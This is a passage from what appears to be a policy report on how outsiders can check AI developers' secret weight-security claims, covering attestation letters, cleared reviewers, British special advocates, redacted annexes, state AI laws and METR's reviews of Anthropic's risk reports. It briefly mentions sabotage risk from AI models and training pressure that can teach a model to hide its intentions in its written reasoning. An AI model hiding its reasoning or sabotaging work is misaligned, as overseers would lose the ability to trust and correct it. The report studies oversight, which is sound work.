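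Disclaimers do not stop people from reading an assessment as support. The Register's headline *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) described a lower grade of assurance as a withdrawal of support, although the board's job was to report on risk. An agency that signs a letter for one AI developer may also appear to favour that company over competitors it has not tested. It could reduce this problem by offering the same test to all developers and publishing every result in the same format.

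The fear of helping attackers is harder to answer. A thief who reads the specimen letter learns that three data centres went untested and that a serious flaw was still open on March 12. The agency could wait to publish until the developer has fixed the flaw. It could also leave out how many sites it tested, but readers would then lose their best means of judging the letter's scope. The thief probably gains less from that number than readers do, since a capable state can count the data centres itself and would try all of them anyway.

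Withdrawing a letter can expose the source of the information that prompted the withdrawal. Suppose the agency learns from a spy that a foreign state has found a way into networks like the developer's. If the agency withdraws the letter the next day, the foreign state may realise that someone has informed on it. If the agency leaves the letter in place, readers go on trusting a conclusion that the agency no longer believes. Short expiry periods help, because a letter that lapses on schedule attracts less attention than one cancelled suddenly. But even with a six-month letter, the public could rely on a false statement for months.

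Concerns about liability and apparent endorsement are mainly reasons to word a letter carefully, but the risk of exposing intelligence could sometimes justify refusing to sign one. A developer that cannot get a letter may need other support, such as a cleared reviewer who has read the report.

### Self-accreditation under the SL5 draft

A developer could also have its own staff sign the letter. In the draft SL5 standard, the company's chief security officer or a site security manager accredits each protected facility, meaning they formally decide that it is fit to hold protected information. Under the American government rules the draft adapts, a government official makes that decision, even if a contractor runs the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

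A security chief has some advantages over a visiting official. The chief knows the site, can enter any room and can inspect it again whenever something changes. Many of the physical requirements are also matters of fact on which honest inspectors would rarely disagree. For example, the draft prohibits windows except where safety codes require them, and sets a five-minute limit for responding to alarms in rooms where protected material is kept outside locked containers. On points like these, a chief's signature may be almost as good as a government's, especially if the chief knows that an outsider could check later.

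But a chief who accredits a site is often judging their own work, and their employer loses money while a data centre stands idle. The parliamentary committee's complaint about self-policing applies more strongly here than it did to Huawei's laboratory, where the government vetted the staff. The company would vet the people as well as accredit the building, because the draft also replaces government clearances with internal ones.

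At SL5, even a conscientious security chief could accredit a room that an intelligence agency knows how to bug. Government accreditors have failures and biases too, but they can draw on secret knowledge of spying methods and do not lose revenue when a data centre opens late. A company's own accreditation should therefore count for much less than a government's as evidence that a site would stop a top-priority state operation.

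The Huawei arrangement suggests a compromise. The company would keep employing the people who inspect its sites, since they have the best access. A government agency would approve the accreditor's appointment and choose which sites to examine, and outside auditors would check the accreditor's independence every year. These safeguards have to be maintained. In 2020, Huawei was late in renewing the letter that gave the laboratory's managing director authority over money and hiring, and it delivered six of nine hardware requests late. A contractual matter also restricted the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the laboratory examined. The public knows about these lapses because the HCSEC Oversight Board published them. If a security chief accredited a site alone, the public would depend on the company to report its own lapses.

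## Cleared reviewers who act for a regulator or the public

An agency that cannot publish its report on a developer's network can still show it to a cleared reviewer, someone outside the agency who has a security clearance and reads the restricted evidence on behalf of people who aren't allowed to. In the SL4 example, the reviewer would read the classified report on the network test, question the testers and tell the public whether the report supports the developer's claim. This could help most with competence and candour, the two premises for which an attestation letter gives outsiders little evidence.

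### Three roles

An inspector employed by a regulator helps it decide whether a developer has met its obligations. If the law allows it, the inspector can demand documents, enter buildings and order changes. The inspector answers to the regulator, so the public has to trust the regulator.

A regulator can also appoint an outside expert, such as a professor of computer security, to advise on a question. The expert may know more than the regulator's staff and does not depend on the regulator for a career. But the expert usually cannot issue orders, and may see only what the regulator arranges for them to see.

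The third role is an advocate for the people who cannot see the evidence. Inspectors and experts are supposed to reach the right answer, whereas an advocate looks for weaknesses in the secret evidence and presents them to whoever decides, usually a judge. An advocate might argue that a two-week test was too short while privately thinking it was long enough, so an advocate's objection is weaker evidence of a problem than the same objection from an inspector. An advocate is also of little use unless someone has the job of ruling on the objections.

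### From appointment to publication

Neither the developer nor the agency that ran the test should choose the reviewer, since both would prefer one who agrees with them. The written terms of appointment should state which question the reviewer must answer, how long the review will last, who pays and what kind of verdict the reviewer may publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

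A reviewer needs a clearance, and the agency must accept that the reviewer has a need to know. In the United States, the reviewer must also sign a nondisclosure agreement.

The reviewer then needs more than the final report. Comparing the report with the public sentence shows whether the sentence is faithful to it, but the report contains only what the agency chose to write down. To judge how candid the report is, the reviewer also needs the test plan, the testers' logs and earlier drafts. Judging the assessment's scope requires the developer's list of every copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, such as a custom model stored in a customer's data centre.

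Reviewers also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer with one week could check only a sample of 20 person-weeks of network testing.

Each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this case as an example of accidental exposure. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google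 supported the work. The paper deals with private evaluators, not government inspectors, but many of the risks are the same.

The RUSI paper rates how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. Permission to read a model's internals, including its weights, is rated high for theft. Access to the computers that run the model is rated high for stolen passwords and for access that continues after the review ends. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and found no shared international standard for granting access. A reviewer of the network test would not normally need to see the weights, which removes the largest risk. The reviewer's notes would still be valuable to a thief because they would describe which attacks came closest to working.

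Some safeguards are cheap. The RUSI paper recommends screening reviewers, logging their sessions, checking their organisations' security and issuing credentials that expire automatically. It also suggests tiering access by a reviewer's clearance or task. Charnock and colleagues add on-site reading rooms and escorts, which other industries already use. A reading room would suit the network test well, since the reviewer could study the logs without taking a copy away.

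The reviewer should question the testers without their managers present. Useful questions include how far the best attack got, what the testers wanted to try but could not, and whether anyone asked them to leave something out. The reviewer can also ask questions that outsiders have raised, such as whether the testers tried taking data from all five data centres at once.

Finally, the agency has to check the reviewer's draft for classified information, and it could use that check to remove criticism. The terms of appointment should therefore let the agency delete classified information but not change the verdict. The published statement should name the reviewer and give the hours spent, the types of document examined and any requests the agency refused. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and a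 reviewer could treat an agency's refusals the same way.

### Special advocates in British courts

Britain's special advocates are the best-documented advocates for excluded people. They are security-cleared lawyers who represent a person's interests in hearings that the person may not attend. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights drew attention to a Canadian procedure in which a cleared lawyer cross-examined witnesses in the applicant's absence. Britain adopted the idea for deportation cases and later for control orders, which restricted the liberty of people the government suspected of involvement in terrorism.

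Sir Anthony Clarke, then a senior English judge, described the work of a special advocate in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* in 2009. The advocate takes instructions from the excluded person before seeing any secret material, then reads the material and considers whether to ask for more documents or for a "gist", a summary that the person may see. The advocate also discusses problems with the government's lawyers, makes submissions to the court and tests the evidence.

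Once special advocates have seen the secret material, they may not communicate with the person they represent unless the court permits it, because even an innocent question could reveal a secret. If an advocate asked where the person was on May 3, the person would learn that the government knew something about May 3. Special advocates are also not accountable to the people whose interests they represent, as the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the Applications for the Appointment of Special Advocates* (2025) explains.

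#### The right to a gist

This restriction was central to *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), a House of Lords case usually called AF (No 3). AF had been under a control order since 2006. The trial judge found that the essence of the case against him was in the secret material and unknown to him, but thought the special advocates had protected him sufficiently.

Shortly before the Lords heard the appeal, the European Court ruled that a special advocate could not do the job "in any useful way" unless the accused knew enough to give the advocate effective instructions. In the court's example, someone alleged to have attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates can offer an alibi without knowing who made the allegation. But the procedure is unfair if the open case consists only of general assertions and the decision rests decisively on secret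 evidence. The Lords applied this ruling to control orders, according to the Inner Temple Library's summary of *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009).

The government had argued that disclosure was unnecessary if the secret evidence was so strong that no answer could make a difference. Lord Justice Sedley, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, thought it "seductively easy" to believe the evidence was that strong after hearing only one side. He said ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination can discredit evidence that seems conclusive. Baroness Hale had observed in an earlier case that authorities elsewhere find, when pushed, that they can disclose more than they first thought.

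For weight security, a page like the specimen letter would be the gist. Outsiders who know only that "government testers found no path to the weights" have little to tell an advocate, but if they know that the test covered two of five data centres and started from an ordinary employee's account, they can suggest specific questions before the advocate reads the report. Baroness Hale also explained that a court could stop the government from relying on crucial material that it refused to disclose. A regulator could adopt a similar rule, barring developers from relying on a secret test unless the agency releases a gist.

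The comparison with control orders is imperfect because a person under a control order has a right to a fair hearing, while readers of a safety case have no such right to challenge it. The ban on communication would also probably do less harm in a review of weight security. The special advocates in AF (No 3) said they could usually test whether evidence was reliable and consistent, but could not supply an innocent explanation that only the excluded person knew. Most members of the public have no private knowledge of a developer's network, so an advocate loses little by being unable to consult them. Current and former employees are an exception, so the advocate should speak to them before the ban takes effect.

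#### The advocates' complaints

In April 2024, 25 practising special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they would take no new appointments until the government fixed defects in the system, the Law Gazette reported. The disputed points included staffing and training. The government published its response to a 2022 review of the system on May 29, the day before Parliament dissolved. In July almost every special advocate on the list wrote to the Attorney General to express disappointment. One of them complained on the UK Human Rights Blog (2024) that support was inadequate, most urgently in Northern Ireland, and that there was no database of secret judgments.

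A cleared reviewer of AI security would need something like that database. Without access to earlier assessments, the reviewer could not tell whether the agency had applied the same standard to other developers or had missed a flaw it found elsewhere. The Attorney General was still making appointments in April 2025, when Temple Garden Chambers' *Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General* (2025) announced one. The protest suggests that the advocates are fairly independent. Barristers with other work can afford to refuse government appointments, whereas a full-time government reviewer may not be able to.

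#### Whether a neutral reviewer is enough

Families of people killed by the 1998 Omagh bomb in Northern Ireland wanted special advocates at the secret hearings of the public inquiry into whether the authorities could have prevented the attack. The inquiry's chairman, Lord Turnbull, refused in November 2025. He ruled that the Inquiries Act 2005 gave no power to include them, and added that he would not have asked for them anyway.

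His main reason was that an inquiry is an investigation, not a contest. He said the inquiry's own lawyers could test the secret evidence just as well as special advocates, and could keep talking to the families afterwards. Special advocates would add cost and delay, and could not tell the families what had happened in the closed hearings. The families replied that nobody independent would be checking the inquiry's work. Lord Turnbull answered that the law required an independent investigation, not a second body to monitor it.

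His argument supports using a neutral expert for AI security, as long as the expert is independent of both the developer and the agency. If the agency reviews its own test, the families' objection is much stronger.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has taken many of these steps with a company's confidential information rather than classified information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage.

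A small METR team received the unredacted draft in August 2025. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, then tried to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

METR's questions exposed at least one mistake. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR's draft review listed six significant issues, and the final version listed three. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

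When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had to assume good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. METR could therefore catch an honest mistake, as it did, but its review is much weaker evidence that nobody was concealing anything. A secret security review has this problem with both the developer and the agency, since either might withhold something.

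Anthropic also had the right to check the 2025 review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later pilot with several companies, which had no right to approve the published report, though METR said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". A company can give up its right to approve a text about its own secrets, but an agency is unlikely to let a reviewer publish without a check for classified information.

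A reviewer with confidential access can still disagree publicly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. RAND's security levels instead describe how capable an attacker a developer can stop. A thorough audit could therefore reach AAL-3 and still conclude that the developer's security is very poor.

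| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditors assume about deception | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Very rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; outside access to the model and some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Achievable, with early pilots done | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, logs and staff interviews | The company is not actively deceiving them, and their samples are representative | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
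| AAL-3 | Several years; authority to examine anything | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections and hardware tests | The company may be cheating with great skill and resources | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

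Only AAL-1 was in use when the paper appeared. According to the paper's timetable, AAL-2 should be feasible by now, but AAL-3 and AAL-4, the only levels meant to deal with deliberate deception, are not. METR's 2025 review had some features of AAL-2, including the use of internal documents and an interview, but its reliance on good faith was closer to AAL-1.

The paper mentions security clearances only at AAL-4, where auditors may need national security information, but in the SL4 example even a brief look at the network test requires one. A "cleared expert" may have only read a summary briefly and taken it on trust, so the published statement should describe the depth of the review as well as the reviewer's clearance.

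The levels also concern deception by the company under audit. Someone who reviews a government test has to consider possible deception by the agency as well. Several AAL-4 methods could help, such as using independent teams. A second team might repeat part of the network test without knowing what the first found.

### Control of clearances, a small pool and silent dissent

The executive branch grants and revokes security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a board hearing an employee's appeal could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An agency that doesn't want to answer a reviewer's questions may therefore be able to end the review by revoking the reviewer's clearance.

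In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend security clearances held by people at Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. A federal judge ruled the order unconstitutional two months later, and the government appealed. A reviewer who knows about such cases might soften a criticism without being asked. This risk matters most when the government has a stake in the result, as the US government does with Anthropic.

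Governments need to be able to remove a reviewer who leaks or turns out to work for a foreign state, but they could do so without giving the reviewed agency control over the removal. A different department could handle the clearance, the appointment could run for a fixed term, and any revocation could trigger a public notice and a secret explanation to a legislative committee. Readers would then at least know that a review had ended early.

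Cleared experts are also scarce. A reviewer of the network test needs to understand state hacking, data centre networks and AI hardware, and many people who understand all three will have worked for an intelligence agency. The Omagh inquiry's legal team shows how small such a pool can be. According to Lord Turnbull, members of his team had worked on all three earlier inquiries in which people applied for special advocates, and some had been special advocates themselves.

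Former officials can be useful reviewers because they know where an agency keeps its records and what a carefully worded finding may leave out. But they may also share the agency's assumptions, have friends there or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a government could apply the same rule to people who move between its agencies and the reviewing body. It could also pair a former official with an academic who has never worked for an agency, though the academic might need many months to get a clearance.

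A reviewer who disagrees with the agency may be unable to explain why publicly. If the reviewer finds that the testers got round the data cap by a secret method, they might be able to say only "I do not agree that the evidence supports the claim". The agency can reply that the reviewer misunderstood the test, and the public cannot tell who is right.

Even so, a bare disagreement can be strong evidence. In the earlier worked example, an endorsement from a second agency that read the report critically raised confidence in the SL4 claim only from 43 to 47 percent. If an equally critical cleared reviewer refuses to endorse the report, confidence should fall from 43 to about 16 percent, because a refusal is four times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

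Readers lose this information if the agency can suppress a refusal. Before the review starts, the agency should therefore agree to a publication date and a few permitted verdicts, such as "supported", "partly supported", "not supported" and "could not examine". The reviewer could explain the reasons in secret to a second cleared expert or a legislative committee. Thieves would learn from a published "not supported" that a weakness may exist, but not where it is, and the agency could be allowed a short delay to get it fixed.

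### Who could appoint reviewers under present law

In Britain, the Law Officers (the Attorney General and the government's other senior legal advisers) appoint special advocates for court proceedings. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can hear secret evidence in a civil case if disclosure would damage national security. A special advocate could therefore take part if someone sued over a government decision about a laboratory's security and the government relied on a classified test. Publishing a safety case does not start court proceedings, so no special advocate would be appointed.

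A British minister could set up a public inquiry, for instance after a major theft of model weights. Its chairman and lawyers could examine secret evidence, though under the Omagh Bombing Inquiry ruling they could not bring in special advocates. The AI Security Institute can employ cleared staff or hire outside experts, but it has no statutory power to enter a laboratory. GCHQ could also let an outside expert read one of its reports, because it controls access to them.

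American agencies such as the NSA can use cleared employees or consultants to check their own assessments. Executive Order 14409 creates no power to inspect how AI developers secure their model weights, so a reviewer would generally need a developer's consent to visit its laboratory. The Senate and House intelligence committees oversee the NSA and have cleared staff who could examine a classified report. Committee members could then comment publicly, within the rules on secrecy.

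The United States has a limited equivalent of special advocates. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears secret applications for surveillance, has been able to appoint outsiders who are eligible for clearances to argue in significant cases. The court has no role in AI safety cases, so Congress would have to create a permanent body for them, as it did for nuclear weapons sites with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

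The European Union has the clearest power to appoint outside experts to examine AI developers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to judge compliance when it lacks the information to do so. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable and potentially harmful ones, must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Article 92 provides for access through technical means, including source code, but does not expressly mention entering buildings, so it is unclear how thoroughly an expert could inspect a data centre.

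The EU's voluntary code of practice also commits its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define the term. The code's provisions on evaluators cover tests of models, not reviews of weight security.

The Commission has much less power over a national agency's secret report. The EU treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and the Commission relies on national authorities to vet people for access to EU classified information. A Commission expert might therefore have the power to question a developer about its network but no right to read what a French or German intelligence agency had found there. The expert would need the American government's permission to read an American agency's report.

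## Redacted annexes

Even with a cleared reviewer, the developer has to decide how much of its safety case to publish. It can publish the claims, the reasoning and most of the evidence in the main document, and put the rest in a restricted annex for the regulator and the reviewer. The public version of the annex is redacted, meaning that some or all of its text is withheld, ideally with a label wherever text is missing.

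### How to split a safety case

In the SL4 example, the public body would contain the SL4 claim, its five sub-claims and the argument that connects them. The annex would contain the agency's report on the network test, details of any unfixed flaws and the network diagrams. Two useful tests of such a split are whether a reader can tell which claims rest on withheld material and whether the conclusion would stand without it.

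Readers can tell which claims rest on withheld material only if the developer labels every gap. Each label should identify the claim that the missing text supports, the kind of document it comes from, who withheld it and why, and who has read it. American freedom-of-information law has had a similar requirement since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a federal appeals court told agencies to itemise the records they withhold and give a legal ground for each item. It matters who withheld the text because the developer and the classifying agency have different secrets. If a label gives only "security" as the reason, the developer could hide an embarrassing mistake behind the agency's classification.

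A reader can ignore the withheld evidence and check whether the rest still supports the conclusion. In the SL4 example, if the developer has published its 116-day copying calculation, that calculation supports a weaker version of the network claim. If the classified test is the only evidence, the claim has no public support. A case that depends on its annex may still be right, and the secrecy may be fully justified, but the developer should say openly that readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

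The reasoning should almost always stay in the public part of the safety case. Google DeepMind's external reviewers needed only a published premise to raise their CrowdStrike objection. If a developer moves its argument for why a two-week test supports an SL4 claim into the annex, it loses this kind of criticism and protects very little sensitive information.

### Classified annexes in environmental review

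American environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Some of these actions are secret. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that allowed agencies to put the classified portions of a statement into annexes and publish the rest. In 2008, for example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, put its analysis of terrorist attacks into a classified appendix to a public statement on its plans for the weapons sites.

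Under its own rule, the Department of Energy withheld a whole document if removing the secret parts would leave essentially meaningless material. The department still had to write the document and use it in making the decision.

The Supreme Court considered a harder case in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). The Navy was building 48 earth-covered ammunition magazines at West Loch, near Pearl Harbor. It acknowledged that they could hold nuclear weapons but, following its usual policy, would neither confirm nor deny plans to store them there. An appeals court ordered the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" impact statement, which would analyse nuclear storage without revealing whether the Navy intended it.

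The Supreme Court reversed that order. The environmental act makes public release of impact statements subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified information. The justices thought the Navy would have to prepare a statement for its own internal use if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch. But nobody could establish in court whether it had done so, so the Court concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

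A labelled annex would not have worked at West Loch, because the label "nuclear storage, classified" would have revealed the secret. A developer could face the same problem if an agency classified the fact that it had tested the developer's network. The developer could not label the gap and would have to make its public case without the test.

The appeals court's idea may still be useful to a developer that adopts it voluntarily. A safety case could include a section on what would happen if the data cap failed at one site, including which alarm would go off and how long a theft would take. Readers would learn how much depends on the cap without learning whether the agency's testers bypassed it. To keep that secret, though, the developer would have to write the section regardless of what the testers found.

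The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its general regulations, including the passage on annexes, in April 2025. The act and the Supreme Court's ruling still apply, as does the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Agencies can therefore still publish an impact statement with a classified annex, and they have the same basic legal reason to do so, but their own procedures now determine how. None of this law applies to a private company's safety case.

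### California's redaction rule

The closest law for AI developers is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". The act does not require a safety case, but a developer could publish one as part of complying.

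A developer that publishes a document to comply with these provisions may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The last two grounds would cover an agency's classified report. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

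For the SL4 example, a label reading "results of a government network test, withheld under federal secrecy law" would probably satisfy the duty to describe. A black bar alone would be enough only if the existence of the test was also secret. The five-year rule is less helpful, because the developer may never have had a copy of the agency's full report.

The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that kept "the testers found no path to the weights" and deleted "but they tested only two sites" might break this rule, even if it had a permitted reason for the deletion.

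Developers can avoid the redaction rule by leaving information out of a document when they write it. The act requires only summaries of a developer's risk assessments, and a summary can omit an awkward finding. The duty to describe and justify redactions applies to text removed from a document, so it does not cover findings that were never included.

The law is also unclear about other companies' secrets. Martinez notes in a law review post that the law lets developers redact only their own trade secrets. To protect a supplier's secrets, a developer may have to argue that some other law requires the redaction, and it is uncertain what would suffice. The SL4 case has this problem in its hardware row, which relies on the chip maker's documentation.

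Readers can do little about an excessive redaction. Lawfare criticised earlier draft bills on AI safety protocols for letting developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, even if this made the public version incomprehensible, with no way to verify or contest the redactions. The California act now requires an explanation for redactions, but only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

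Under the act, large developers use a separate confidential channel to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Developers have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the office might never learn of a silent theft by a foreign state.

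### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely follows California's law in many respects, so a developer can probably prepare much the same redacted documents for both states.

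The December version would have given readers more information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that it would have required a large developer to have its safety and security protocols independently audited each year and to publish a summary of the audit "with appropriate redactions". Two state offices could also have seen the unredacted protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act drops the third-party audit, and with it a summary that, even if heavily redacted, would have come from somebody other than the developer.

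The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for published summaries rather than redacted originals. Companies that sign it agree to publish summarised versions of their safety framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything whose publication would undermine their safety or security measures. They send the full versions to the European Commission's AI Office.

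The code allows redactions in model reports when national security law requires them. An American developer could therefore have to redact a classified American assessment from the annex it sends to the AI Office, as well as from the public version.

### METR's comments on redactions

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to confidential material, and its reviews are the best examples of how an outsider can comment on redactions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR received the full text and judged the redactions in the public version on four points: how much and what kind of text Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it had reasonably balanced those reasons against the public's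 interest in transparency, and whether any missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic made five redactions, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

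The distinction between public safety and operational security helps readers judge a developer's motives for redacting information. Withholding a recipe for a pathogen protects everyone, whereas withholding details of how the developer's monitoring works mainly protects the monitoring. In the second case, readers may reasonably want to know whether the monitoring is effective.

METR's check covered only text that Anthropic had written and then removed. METR did not judge whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic shared in private messages, some of it important. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than the published score. This information was not in any of the five redactions. It made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more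 inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments.

In its review of a different Anthropic report from February, METR (2026) assessed the conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Its agreement depended on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A cleared reviewer could do the same for a weight-security case by giving one verdict on the published evidence and another on the published and secret evidence together.

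#### Statements that nothing important is missing

A short statement about redactions can be useful even if it reveals nothing about their content. METR removed some material from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including long extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato of METR said publicly that none of the redactions had affected the evaluation's conclusions.

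METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report covers the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens by stating that, except where it indicates otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". A reader who trusts METR can therefore treat the published evidence as roughly the whole case.

METR acknowledged the weaknesses of this statement. It noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant, a subjective judgment, and it left out some interesting supporting details without comment. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to maintain good relations with the companies. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information. In principle, this right could have biased the report, as a developer's right to cite only the best of three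 reviews could. Companies with bad results would have had more reason to leave, and readers would not have known they had taken part.

#### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had access to internal test scores, computing data and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the full report METR submitted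 to the company was about 100 pages long.

The public version shows readers clearly where the gaps are. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But the public version leaves out much of the evidence for those conclusions. It reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined measure of many benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which supports the headline figure. It omits most of METR's evidence about what might slow progress down, so readers have much less basis for judging METR's warning that progress could accelerate further. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

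Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. He may be right about the subpoena. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. The redacted evidence may therefore not all support the same conclusion.

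Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That danger is a real reason not to publish, similar to an agency's reason for hiding an unpatched flaw. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect it from competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how many of them it would have made for safety reasons alone.

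Redaction can also change the meaning of a public document without making any sentence in it false. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read both the public and private versions, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

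The published sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have understood it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low for the models in question, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. A statement about a security level could mislead in the same way, since "The weights do not yet have SL4 protection" would be true both of a developer that is missing one control and of one whose weights an amateur could steal.

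#### Who sees Anthropic's unredacted text

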